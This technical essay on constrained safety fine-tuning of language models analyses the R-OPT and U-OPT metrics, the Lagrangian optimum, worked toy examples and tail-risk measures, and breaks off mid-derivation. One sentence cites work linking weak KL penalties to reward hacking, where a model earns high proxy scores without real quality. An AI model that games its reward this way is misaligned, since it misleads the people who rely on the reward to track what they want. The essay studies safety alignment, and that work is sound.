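# Measuring how far a fine-tuned language model falls short of the constrained optimum on reward and on constraint utility

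## The constrained fine-tuning problem and its optimum

Constrained fine-tuning trains a language model to maximize a reward, usually for helpfulness, while keeping its average score on other measures, such as safety, at or above a required level. The mathematical problem has one best solution, which can be written as a formula. Real training runs miss it, so the tuned model may earn less reward than the best solution, have a different level of safety, or both. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) named the gap in reward R-OPT and the gap in the other measures U-OPT. Both are distances from the best solution, so interpreting them requires knowing what that solution is.

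### Scores and the reference policy

A language model is treated here as a policy, a rule that gives each prompt x a probability distribution over possible responses y. Fine-tuning on human preferences starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which has already been trained on examples of good answers. People choose the better of two responses from this policy, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden score r(x, y). The probability that a person prefers one response to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first response's score minus the second's. People therefore prefer a response that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. Adding ten points to the score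 of every response to a prompt leaves these predictions unchanged, which complicates safety requirements.

The last stage of training adjusts the model to raise its average reward, minus a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away from π_ref. J(π) is the regularised reward, and β > 0 sets how heavily it penalises this divergence.

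The KL penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller KL penalties to more reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without the quality they should track. The same paper points out that maximising reward subject to a cap on the KL divergence yields the same family of policies as penalising the divergence. Sweeping the penalty traces out the highest reward available at each cap, so one can read β as the reward that an extra nat of divergence has to add.

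### Why safety enters as a constraint

Helpfulness and safety can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer, where a complete, well-organised answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Refusing every request would make a model safe but useless. Dai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings, and maximised reward subject to a limit on cost.

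An alternative to imposing a constraint is to add the safety score to the reward with a fixed weight and train on the sum. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against this when the requirement is non-negotiable, because the weight sets the trade-off between reward and safety but only indirectly determines the resulting level of safety. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give a certain class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. A method that adjusts the weight during training met the target for 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid, with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer grid might well have included a weight that works, so the experiment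 is evidence that tuning weights is laborious but not that it can't succeed.

Their point about accountability seems stronger. Anyone can check whether average safety meets a stated minimum, and lowering that minimum is a visible decision. Lowering the weight on safety relaxes it just as surely but looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a weight is the better tool for a soft preference with no natural threshold, and someone who regards harmlessness as one good among several could fairly treat it as such a preference.

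A constraint on average cost can be met even if a few responses are very harmful, as long as enough of the others are harmless. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to every prompt to be safe, but they relaxed this to a constraint on expected cost because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee the stricter requirement. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces their enforcement method but keeps the average, and notes that its objective does not guarantee that each sample is safe.

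### The problem in symbols

Let g(x, y) be the safety score, higher for safer responses. The requirement is that the tuned policy beat the reference policy's average score by a margin b. Define the constraint utility as

h(x, y) = g(x, y) − (average of g under π_ref) − b

and the problem becomes: maximise J(π) subject to E_π[h] ≥ 0. Its solution is the constrained optimum, π*. With several requirements there are several utilities, one for each, and nothing below changes except that λh becomes a sum.

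A margin over the reference policy is mathematically equivalent to a plain threshold on g, but Huang and colleagues prefer the margin because of the Bradley-Terry property described above. Preference data determine only the score differences between responses to the same prompt, so a learned safety score can carry an arbitrary offset for each prompt, and a threshold on such a score may mean very little. The offsets cancel when scores are compared with those of the reference policy. Dai and colleagues avoid the problem by having crowdworkers also label each response as safe or unsafe, so that the cost model learns to put zero at the boundary. Zhang and colleagues subtract the reference policy's average score for each prompt, while Huang and colleagues subtract one overall average. Both give the same constraint once averaged over prompts, and therefore the same optimum.

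### The multiplier as a price

The standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price on the constraint. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ E_π[h]

and the dual function D(λ) is the largest value of L over all policies. Suppose a policy meets the constraint. Then λ E_π[h] is zero or positive, so J(π) ≤ L(π, λ) ≤ D(λ). Every value of D is therefore a ceiling on the regularised reward of every admissible policy, whatever λ one happened to pick. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, call this weak duality, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the problem. (They write problems as minimisations, so their bound is a floor.)

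The tightest upper bound on J(π*) is D(λ*), where λ* is the multiplier that minimises D. Strong duality means that this bound equals the optimum, D(λ*) = J(π*). It can fail in general, but it holds here because the problem is convex and strictly feasible. The problem is convex because average reward and average utility are linear in the policy's probabilities and the KL divergence is convex. Strict feasibility means that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) notes that such a policy is easy to find, since it can ignore usefulness and refuse anything risky. This policy also gives an upper bound on λ*. If it exceeds the constraint threshold by ξ, then λ* is at most the regularised reward it gives up relative to π*, divided by ξ.

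Strong duality has a consequence that later matters a good deal, complementary slackness. Chain the inequalities at the optimum:

J(π*) = D(λ*) ≥ J(π*) + λ* E_π*[h] ≥ J(π*)

The two ends of the chain of inequalities are equal, so everything between them is equal as well, and λ* times the average utility of π* must be zero. The optimum therefore meets the constraint exactly whenever λ* is positive. If the optimum has slack, λ* is zero and removing the constraint would not change it.

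λ* is called a price because raising the required margin b by a small amount δ lowers the best attainable J by about λ*δ, and never by less. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) refer to a shadow price for harmfulness in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*.

### The formula for the optimum

For most constrained problems the dual function is itself hard to compute. The KL penalty makes this one easy. Fix λ and a prompt, and write s = r + λh for the combined score. Define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy:

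π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(s(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = E_ref[exp(s(x, y)/β)]

Z(x) is just the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives s = β ln(π_λ/π_ref) + β ln Z. Put this into the quantity that the dual function maximises, and for any policy π

E_π[s] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term on the right does not depend on π at all. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π_λ. So π_λ is the unique maximiser and β ln Z is the maximum. Averaging over prompts,

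D(λ) = β E_x ln E_ref[exp((r + λh)/β)]

and, by strong duality, the constrained optimum is the reweighted policy at the right price: π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((r + λ* h)/β). Huang and colleagues reach the same result through a classical identity of Donsker and Varadhan. Wachi and colleagues draw a practical corollary from it. Because exponentials multiply, one can tilt the reference policy towards reward first and tilt the result towards safety afterwards, or do it the other way round, and arrive at the same π*.

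The problem is now a search over one number, λ, instead of over all possible policies. The slope of D at λ is the average utility of π_λ. Chittepu and colleagues show that the second derivative is the variance of the safety score under π_λ, averaged over prompts and divided by β, which cannot be negative. (They state both results for a quantity that must stay below a limit, so their signs are reversed.) Raising λ therefore never lowers average utility, and bisection finds the point where it crosses zero. If average utility is already at or above zero when λ = 0, then λ* = 0 and no search is needed. The formula for D involves only responses from the reference policy, so one can estimate D from samples before any training.

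### An example with three responses

Take one prompt, β = 1, and a model that can do only three things.

| Response | π_ref | Reward r | Utility h | Best policy ignoring safety | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer | 1/2 | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 | −1 | 0.80 | 1/2 |
| Safe answer | 1/4 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | +1 | 0.13 | 1/3 |
| Refusal | 1/4 | 0 | +1 | 0.07 | 1/6 |

The reference policy's average utility is −1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 0. So with b = 0, h equals the raw safety score, and the constraint requires the tuned policy to be at least as safe on average as the reference policy.

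The normalising constant is

Z(λ) = (1/2)(6)e^(−λ) + (1/4)(2)e^λ + (1/4)(1)e^λ = 3e^(−λ) + (3/4)e^λ

At λ = 0, Z is 3.75. The optimal policy without the safety constraint gives the unsafe answer 80% of the time, so its average utility is −0.6, which violates the constraint. The optimal λ minimises D(λ) = ln Z(λ). The derivative is zero when 3e^(−λ) = (3/4)e^λ, or e^(2λ) = 4, so λ* = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. At this value, the three terms of Z are 3/2, 1 and 1/2, which sum to 3. Dividing each by 3 gives π* = (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and D(λ*) = ln 3 ≈ 1.099.

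One can check this without duality. The average reward of π* is (1/2)ln 6 + (1/3)ln 2 ≈ 1.127 and its KL divergence from π_ref is about 0.028, so J(π*) is about 1.099. Its average utility is −1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 0, so the constraint holds with equality, as it must when the Lagrange multiplier is positive. The reference policy has the same average utility and a J of about 1.069. The gain from optimal fine-tuning here is therefore 0.029, which comes from moving some probability from refusals to safe answers.

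Other multipliers give other policies:

| λ | Chance of unsafe answer | Average utility | J(π_λ) | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 1.322 | 1.322 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.19 | 1.213 | 1.117 |
| ln 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| 1 | 0.35 | +0.30 | 0.847 | 1.145 |

The last column never drops below 1.099, as weak duality requires. The fourth column exceeds 1.099 only for policies that break the constraint. At λ = 1 the policy is safer than the constraint requires and loses a quarter of a point of J as a result. Someone who had fixed the weight in advance at 0.5 or 1, which both look reasonable, would have solved a different problem from the one intended.

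In the example, raising the margin from b = 0 to b = 0.1 lowers the best attainable J from 1.099 to 1.024. This loss of 0.074 is close to the first-order estimate from the multiplier, 0.1λ* ≈ 0.069. Always refusing has J = −ln 4 and exceeds the constraint by 1, so the bound from Wachi and colleagues limits λ* to at most ln 3 + ln 4 ≈ 2.48, well above its actual value. If the unsafe answer earned a reward of zero, the optimal policy without the constraint would be (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), with an average utility of +0.2, so the constraint would have slack and λ* would be zero.

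Strict feasibility fails at b = 1 because only policies that never give the unsafe answer meet the requirement, and none of them exceeds it. D then keeps falling towards ln 0.75 as λ grows but never reaches it, so no finite λ minimises D. Chittepu and colleagues restrict their search to a bounded interval of multipliers partly because the minimum may lie at infinity.

The optimal policy depends on the chosen margin b. In this example, it gives the unsafe answer half the time because b = 0 only requires it to do no worse than the reference policy, which is also unsafe half the time. Reducing that rate to 5% requires b = 0.9. The Lagrange multiplier then rises to about 2.17, and the best J falls to −0.02, far below the untuned reference policy's score.

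### Two different optima

So far π has ranged over all probability distributions. A real model is a network with a fixed architecture, so training can reach only the policies that some setting of its weights produces. Zhang and colleagues distinguish maximising J over the weights from maximising it over all distributions, under the same constraint. Every policy the network can produce is also a distribution, so the best setting of the weights can't achieve a higher J than π* and may achieve a lower one.

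If a network is not expressive enough to give the safe answer and the refusal different probabilities, its best policy under the constraint is the reference policy. That policy has J ≈ 1.069, compared with 1.099 for π*, and further training would not close the gap.

The formula for π* is hard to use directly because it scores whole responses, while language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Converting it into next-token probabilities would require summing over every possible continuation, which is intractable, as Chittepu and colleagues note. Practitioners must instead train a network to approximate π*. For any fixed λ, the best distribution has a closed form, but *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) observes that the same objective is non-concave in the network's parameters, so practical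 methods alternate between approximate training and adjustments to λ. Weak duality still holds when optimizing over the parameters, but strong duality may not, in which case even the best multiplier may not recover the best policy.

Ramirez and colleagues give a small example in which replacing a constraint with a fixed-weight penalty fails. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 (π here is the ordinary number), subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε lies between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. Suppose the constraint is replaced by a penalty c sin x with c fixed. For every c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint. For every c above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint by more than necessary and makes cos x as large as possible. At c = 1 the two endpoints tie. No fixed weight gives the right answer, not even the true Lagrange multiplier. When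 the optimisation is over distributions, however, training on r + λ* h with the weight held fixed does recover π*, and the only difficulty is that λ* is not known beforehand.

A one-variable toy example cannot show how much this affects a large transformer. That depends on how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy, which Zhang and colleagues bound with a constant ν, the parametrisation gap. They compare against the optimum over all distributions. This is the stricter choice and has the advantage of being the same for every architecture, but a shortfall against it combines training error with the limits of what the network can represent.

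## Defining the reward gap and the utility gap

Zhang and colleagues use two numbers to measure how far a tuned policy π lies from the constrained optimum π*:

R-OPT(π) = | E_π[r̂(x, y; π)] − E_π*[r̂(x, y; π*)] |

U-OPT(π) = max_i | E_π[h_i(x, y)] − E_π*[h_i(x, y)] |

Each average runs over prompts and over the responses of the policy in the subscript. The hat on r marks the reward of a response after its share of the KL penalty:

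r̂(x, y; π) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

r̂ lowers the reward of responses that π gives more often than the reference policy and raises the reward of those it gives less often. In the three-response example, where β = 1, the optimum gives the safe answer a third of the time instead of a quarter, so that answer's reward of 0.69 drops by ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29. Refusals fall from a quarter to a sixth, which raises their reward from zero to 0.41. The unsafe answer keeps its probability of one half and its reward of 1.79. The average of r̂ under π* is 1.099, which is J(π*). For any policy, the average of r̂ is the regularised reward, so R-OPT is |J(π) − J(π*)|.

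The h_i are the constraint utilities, one for each requirement. Each is a raw score g_i minus the reference policy's average and minus the margin b_i. Both subtractions cancel when one policy's average is taken from another's, so U-OPT is the largest difference in average raw score, and the margins affect it only by determining π*. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes neither metric, because both policies answer the same prompts. This is convenient, since preference data leave such constants undetermined. (In the paragraph that leads into their main theorem, Zhang and colleagues swap the names of the two metrics. Their definitions and the theorem itself use them as above.)

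If both numbers are zero, the policy is π*, because a U-OPT of zero means the policy meets every constraint, and only one policy that does so attains the maximum of J. Neither number alone is enough to show that the policy is π*. In the example, a policy that always gives the unsafe answer has an average reward of ln 6 and a KL divergence of ln 2, so its J is ln 3, the same as that of π*. Its R-OPT is therefore zero, but its U-OPT is 1, the largest value possible here.

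### Four policies and their scores

The table gives scores for four other policies in the same example. The reward gap is J(π*) − J(π), so it is positive when π has a lower reward than the optimum π*. The utility gap is the average utility of π minus that of π*, so it is positive when π is safer than π*.

| Policy | Unsafe, safe, refusal | J(π) | Reward gap | Utility gap | R-OPT | U-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
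| Reference | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.069 | 0.029 | 0 | 0.029 | 0 |
| Unconstrained optimum | 0.80, 0.13, 0.07 | 1.322 | −0.223 | −0.6 | 0.223 | 0.6 |
| Cautious | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.621 | 0.477 | +0.5 | 0.477 | 0.5 |
| Refuser | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0 | 0.549 | 0 |

The untuned reference policy has the best scores of the four. Small values of R-OPT and U-OPT are therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning achieved anything, unless the reference policy's own values are much larger. The refuser gives the unsafe answer exactly as often as π* does, so its U-OPT is zero, but it refuses whenever it could have answered safely, and only R-OPT reflects this.

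### Absolute values and signs

π* has the highest regularised reward of all policies that meet the constraints. A negative reward gap therefore proves that a policy breaks at least one of them, and the absolute value in R-OPT throws this information away. Judged by the last two columns of the table, the unconstrained optimum and the cautious policy look like similar failures, and the unconstrained optimum looks like the better of the two on reward. But it gives the unsafe answer 80% of the time, where the constraint allows 50%, and the cautious policy does so 25% of the time.

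Wachi and colleagues avoid this with one-sided measures. They bound the signed reward gap and, for safety, the violation [b − G(π)]₊, where G(π) is the average safety score, b is here the required level, and [z]₊ is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The violation is 0.6 for the unconstrained optimum and zero for the other three policies. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, by Wei, Guo and colleagues, likewise gives separate guarantees for suboptimality and constraint violation. Measures like these penalize a policy that is safer than required only for the reward it gives up, whereas U-OPT also penalizes the extra safety. Since a safety constraint sets only a minimum, the one-sided version seems closer to what a developer wants to know.

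Still, there are reasons to want both sides. The one-sided pair comes from learning theory, where the usual criterion for successful learning is that a model trained on enough samples is very likely to come close to the lowest achievable loss. In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) added the condition that the model also be approximately feasible. They note that feasibility often takes priority over performance, and a model can come close to the optimal loss and still break its constraints. In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021), Chamon and other colleagues allowed some fixed slack in the optimality condition. If that slack covers the whole range of the loss, every model meets the condition and only feasibility is left to learn.

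Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Everywhere Learning* that the optimality condition should be two-sided. They train models to meet a constraint at essentially every data point, but in practice one can enforce it only at the sampled points. The sampled problem is therefore easier than the real one, and its solution may achieve a lower loss than the true constrained optimum by violating the constraint outside the sample. An upper bound on the loss would not catch this. A language model could likewise meet its safety constraint on the training prompts, violate it on others, and earn more reward than π* as a result. Measuring the violation on fresh prompts should also reveal this, so taking the absolute value of the reward gap provides a second check.

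A similar argument supports U-OPT. Excess safety often means that the multiplier in training was too high, and someone who wants to know whether an algorithm finds π* should count that as an error. The two versions measure different things, so the simplest solution is to report signed gaps, from which readers can compute both the absolute values and the positive parts.

### Regularised or raw reward

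R-OPT compares rewards after the KL penalty. Users of a model never see that penalty, which is a reason to compare average raw rewards instead, and the choice changes the ranking even in the small example. The average raw reward of π* is 1.127. The raw shortfalls are 0.058 for the reference policy, −0.399 for the unconstrained optimum, 0.332 for the cautious policy and 0.231 for the refuser. The refuser has a smaller raw shortfall than the cautious policy, although it was the worst of the four on regularised reward. Its penalty is larger because it dropped one response altogether and doubled the probability of another, which gives it a KL divergence from the reference policy of 0.347 nats, twice that of the cautious policy.

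A more basic problem with raw reward is that π* does not maximise it. A policy that gives the unsafe answer half the time and the safe answer half the time, and never refuses, meets the constraint and has an average reward of 1.242, which is higher than that of π*. A negative raw gap therefore does not prove a violation. After the KL penalty, the same policy has a J of 0.896, which is 0.203 below the optimum. Comparisons with π* should therefore use the KL-penalised reward, which π* was built to maximise.

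The choice of β expresses how little someone trusts the reward model far from the reference policy, so two teams with the same scores and the same model could reasonably choose different values. Changing β changes both J and π*. If average reward and KL divergence are published separately, a reader can compute J(π) for any β, but would still have to find the new π*.

### Several constraints and their units

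With one constraint, the maximum in U-OPT is taken over a single difference, so it has no effect. Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments with two constraints, tuning a model for helpfulness while requiring gains in both harmlessness and humour. U-OPT is then the larger of the two differences. Taking the maximum has the advantage that no violation can exceed U-OPT, however many constraints there are. This is because the optimum π* meets every constraint, so a policy can't fall further below a required level than it falls below π*.

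Because U-OPT records only the largest difference, it does not show which constraint is responsible or how many others are nearly as bad. A model that misses harmlessness by 0.3 and matches the optimum on humour scores the same as one that misses both by 0.3. A sum of absolute differences would separate them, but it grows with the number of constraints, and many trivial misses could produce a larger total than a single serious miss. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) uses the Euclidean length of the list of differences, which lies between the maximum and the sum. A sum of signed differences would be the worst choice, since a surplus of humour could offset a deficit of harmlessness.

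Reporting the constraints only separately can mislead too. Elenter and colleagues trained a classifier to predict reoffending under several fairness constraints and tracked which constraints held during training. After accuracy had settled, each constraint but one failed in 30–45% of the iterations, and at least one failed in 85%. Anyone reading the constraints one at a time would have thought the classifier much closer to compliance than it was. It seems best to list all the signed differences, followed by the maximum.

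The differences also need a common scale, which the definition of U-OPT does not supply. Zhang and colleagues required gains of 3 to 9 points on one safety model's score in their experiments with a single safety constraint. In the harmlessness and humour experiments, which used other scoring models, the required gains ran from 0.1 to 1.2. A U-OPT of 0.5 would be a small miss in the first setting but could be the entire required gain in the second. Multiplying a safety score and its margin by ten leaves the optimum and R-OPT unchanged, but makes U-OPT ten times larger and λ* ten times smaller. When two scores are on different scales, the maximum therefore tends to come from the one with the larger numbers.

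Dividing each difference by the standard deviation of its score under the reference policy would remove the arbitrary scale. Multiplying each difference by λ* would also remove it and would convert the difference into units of reward. The same weighting links the two gaps. R-OPT has a milder version of the scale problem. If r and β both grow tenfold, π* stays the same but R-OPT grows tenfold. R-OPT divided by β does not change, and it is measured in nats.

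### Constraints with slack at the optimum

When a constraint binds, the average utility of π* is zero, so comparing a policy with π* gives the same result as comparing it with the required level. The two comparisons differ when the optimum has slack. In the example, this happens when the unsafe answer earns no reward and π* is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), with an average utility of +0.2. The reference policy still has an average utility of zero, so it meets the requirement exactly but falls short of π* by 0.2. Its reward gap is 0.050.

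Comparison with π* is the right way to judge whether training found the optimum. Comparison with zero would reveal nothing wrong with the reference policy, and it would make π* look 0.2 too cautious, as though reward had been sacrificed for needless safety, when no other policy has a higher reward. Elenter and colleagues also use the ideal solution for comparison in their theory. They bound the distance between its constraint values and those of a trained model, and point out that this is a stronger result than a bound on infeasibility because the ideal solution is feasible.

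U-OPT does not show whether a difference in utility matters. A policy that has less slack than the optimum but still meets the required level violates no constraint, and since the Lagrange multiplier of a slack constraint is zero, the problem gives no reason to value the missing utility. With several constraints, the largest difference may well belong to a slack one. A model could then have a poor U-OPT because it is less funny than the optimum, even though it easily meets the humour requirement and matches the optimum on harmlessness. To spot this, a reader needs the average utility of π* on each constraint as well as the difference.

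### Violations that cancel over time

Constrained reinforcement learning has its own version of the two gaps. It studies an agent that acts over many episodes and changes its policy between them, and it usually adds up the errors along the way. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways of adding. Let π_k be the policy in episode k. In the notation used here, the stronger measures are

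Σ_k [J(π*) − J(π_k)]₊ and max_i Σ_k [−E_πk[h_i]]₊

The weaker measures are the same sums without the positive parts, so an episode with extra safety offsets an episode with a violation. Efroni and colleagues call this error cancellation. A bound on the strong sums implies a bound on the weak ones, but not the reverse. Efroni and colleagues could prove strong bounds for algorithms that solve a linear program for the whole constrained problem, but only weak bounds for algorithms that adjust a Lagrange multiplier. The Lagrange multiplier algorithms require less computation and are more common in practice.

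*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) shows that an algorithm that alternates between a policy that is too safe and one that is not safe enough can have a weak sum of exactly zero, for both reward and constraint, and still be unsafe in every second episode. Multiplier methods tend to oscillate in this way. The policy overshoots, the multiplier corrects it too far, and the average over all episodes converges even though the latest policy does not. Müller and colleagues damp the oscillation by adding regularising terms for the policy and the multiplier. They prove that the strong sums then grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average violation per episode goes to zero. Their proof only covers problems small enough for the algorithm to keep a table of every state and action, and a language model's problem is too large for that.

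Training can also oscillate in the three-response example. Suppose it alternates between the unconstrained optimum, which has utility −0.6, and the policy π_λ for λ = ln 4, which is (0.20, 0.53, 0.27) and has utility +0.6. The average signed violation is zero, and the average positive part is 0.3. The reward gaps are −0.223 and 0.609, which only partly cancel and average 0.193. The KL penalty makes J strictly concave, so the average J of two different policies is lower than the J of their mixture. A mixture with an average utility of zero cannot have a higher J than π*, so the average reward gap stays positive even when the signed violations cancel. Both can cancel exactly, as Müller and colleagues describe, only if the objective has no such penalty.

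The need to clip the reward sum is less obvious. Müller and colleagues concede that one might let unusually high returns make up for low ones, as an investor would, while refusing to let safe episodes make up for unsafe ones. They clip both anyway, giving the example of an operator who pays out no more than a law-abiding agent could have earned. Returns above that ceiling are worthless to the agent, so they should not offset low ones. The argument seems even stronger for a language model, because only policies that break a constraint can achieve regularised reward above J(π*).

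R-OPT and U-OPT are each computed for one policy at a time, so errors in different rounds of training can't cancel unless someone averages the signed gaps over the rounds. Errors on different prompts can cancel within a single policy's U-OPT, because it averages over prompts before taking the absolute value. For example, a model that is 0.6 less safe than the optimum on half the prompts and 0.6 safer on the other half has a U-OPT of zero.

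### Averages and tails

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem safety compensation. In their smallest example, a model answers two prompts. One answer has a harm cost of −10 and the other a cost of +5, where anything above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a constraint on average cost even though half of its answers are unsafe. They also took a model with an average cost below the threshold and nearly half its responses unsafe, and trained it further under the average constraint. It got no safer, because it already met the constraint.

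Peng and colleagues instead replace each cost C with its positive part before averaging. A very safe response then counts as zero and cannot offset an unsafe one, so the average is zero only if every response is safe. In training, safe responses contribute only their reward, while unsafe ones also incur a penalty. But because an average of positive parts can never fall below zero, no policy can satisfy the constraint with slack. Strict feasibility therefore fails, and the duality theory behind π* no longer applies. Peng and colleagues accordingly treat λ as a penalty weight that only rises, up to a cap, rather than as a multiplier to solve for.

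They compared their method with Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF, which constrains the average cost, and with Wachi and colleagues' stepwise method. All three methods start from the same two models. The table gives the average cost and the share of safe responses according to the cost model.

| Training method | Alpaca-7B: average cost | Alpaca-7B: safe | Llama3.2-3B: average cost | Llama3.2-3B: safe |
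|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 7.51 | 41.6% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| Stepwise | −8.32 | 80.7% | 4.12 | 53.7% |
| Rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% | −12.43 | 91.5% |

Safe RLHF brought Llama3.2-3B's average cost comfortably below the threshold of zero but left nearly a quarter of its responses unsafe, which is good evidence that compensation happens in real models. The evidence that rectified training fixes this is less clear. It also lowered the average cost, so some of its advantage may come from a general increase in safety, which a stricter margin would also have produced. The cost model used in training also graded the responses. When GPT-4 judged responses to a different mix of prompts, it found 72% of the rectified Alpaca model's responses safe, against 51% for Safe RLHF. Rectified training still ranked higher, though both rates were much lower than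 under the cost model.

Checking individual cases rather than averages matters even more when there are several constraints. Boero and colleagues observe that every constraint can hold on average even though no region of the data satisfies all of them, because different regions violate different constraints. They measure feasibility as the probability that a constraint holds at a random data point, rather than the average amount by which it holds. Unlike an average, this measure ignores the size of a violation, so it counts a slight one the same as a catastrophic one.

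Tail measures reflect both how often bad outcomes occur and how bad they are. The usual one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the average score within the worst fraction α of outcomes. In the three-response example with α = 1/2, the CVaR of utility is −1 for π*, because the worst half of its responses are all unsafe, and 0 for the cautious policy. With α = 1/4, it is −1 for both. The choice of α therefore determines whether CVaR distinguishes a model that is unsafe half the time from one that is unsafe a quarter of the time.

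Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of cost. They require the tuned policy's cost to be lower than the reference policy's at every quantile, so that, for example, its median response is less harmful than the reference policy's median response, and its worst 1% of responses are less harmful than the reference policy's worst 1%. Developers can weight the quantiles to choose where to be strict, and putting all the weight on the worst ones gives CVaR. In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, the version trained with CVaR weights had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, and 97% of its responses were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. A utility gap based on average cost would therefore rank Safe RLHF higher, which is the wrong order for anyone worried about rare, severe harm.

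There are two reasons for caution about that result. First, Chittepu and colleagues' constraint adds up the tuned policy's improvements across quantiles and ignores the quantiles where it gets worse, so a policy could satisfy it by making harmless responses even more harmless. They acknowledge that their guarantee needs the worsening to vanish, and report that it typically shrinks towards zero as training converges. Second, the advantage narrowed on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the CVaR model's response 28.6% of the time and Safe RLHF's 24.9%, with a spread of about seven points between training runs.

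Most training methods, including that of Wei and colleagues, constrain average utility because a limit on every response is hard to train for. The formula for π* depends on that choice. It applies a single λ* to every prompt, so π* produces more unsafe responses where they add the most reward for the utility lost, and safer responses to other prompts offset them. A model that matches π* perfectly can therefore still be dangerous on some prompts.

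Someone who rejects that trade has to change the constraint, which also changes the optimum used for comparison. If every response in the example must be safe, the best policy is (0, 2/3, 1/3), with a regularised reward of −0.288. The cautious policy's reward gap then changes from 0.477 to −0.909, and the policy goes from being 0.5 safer than the optimum to 0.5 less safe. Its U-OPT is the same in both cases.

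## How the two gaps are linked

One equation connects a policy's reward gap to its utility gap, and it follows in a few lines from the formula for π*.

### A formula for the reward gap

The derivation of π* already contains most of what is needed. With a single constraint, it showed that for each prompt and any policy π

E_π[r + λh] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π_λ)

Set λ = λ*, so that π_λ is π*, and average over prompts. The left side becomes J(π) + λ* E_π[h]. On the right, β ln Z becomes D(λ*), which equals J(π*) by strong duality. Rearranging gives

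J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π ‖ π*) + λ* E_π[h]

Every ingredient here is standard. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, prove the version without a constraint, where the reward gap equals β KL(π ‖ π*). They describe it as a special case of a result in O'Donoghue's *On the connection between Bregman divergence and value* (2022), which covers agents that act over many steps. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) also has a many-step version, with the divergence summed over the steps. For a language model each step is a token, so KL(π ‖ π*) sums the divergences between the two models' next-token distributions, averaged over text that π generates. Poor predictions that follow text π would never generate therefore add nothing to it.

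The constraint adds λ* E_π[h], which is the policy's slack or violation valued at the constraint's price. It is positive for a policy with slack and negative for one that violates the constraint. The divergence term is never negative, and it is zero only when π = π*. Since λ* times the average utility of π* is zero, one can also write the equation with both gaps in it:

reward gap = β KL(π ‖ π*) + λ* × utility gap

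With several constraints, the last term is a sum over them. A constraint with slack at the optimum has a Lagrange multiplier of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum, however large its utility gap.

### What a violation can buy

If a policy meets the constraint, neither term is negative, so it cannot beat π*. A policy that falls short of the required level by v has E_π[h] = −v, and its lead over the optimum is

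J(π) − J(π*) = λ* v − β KL(π ‖ π*)

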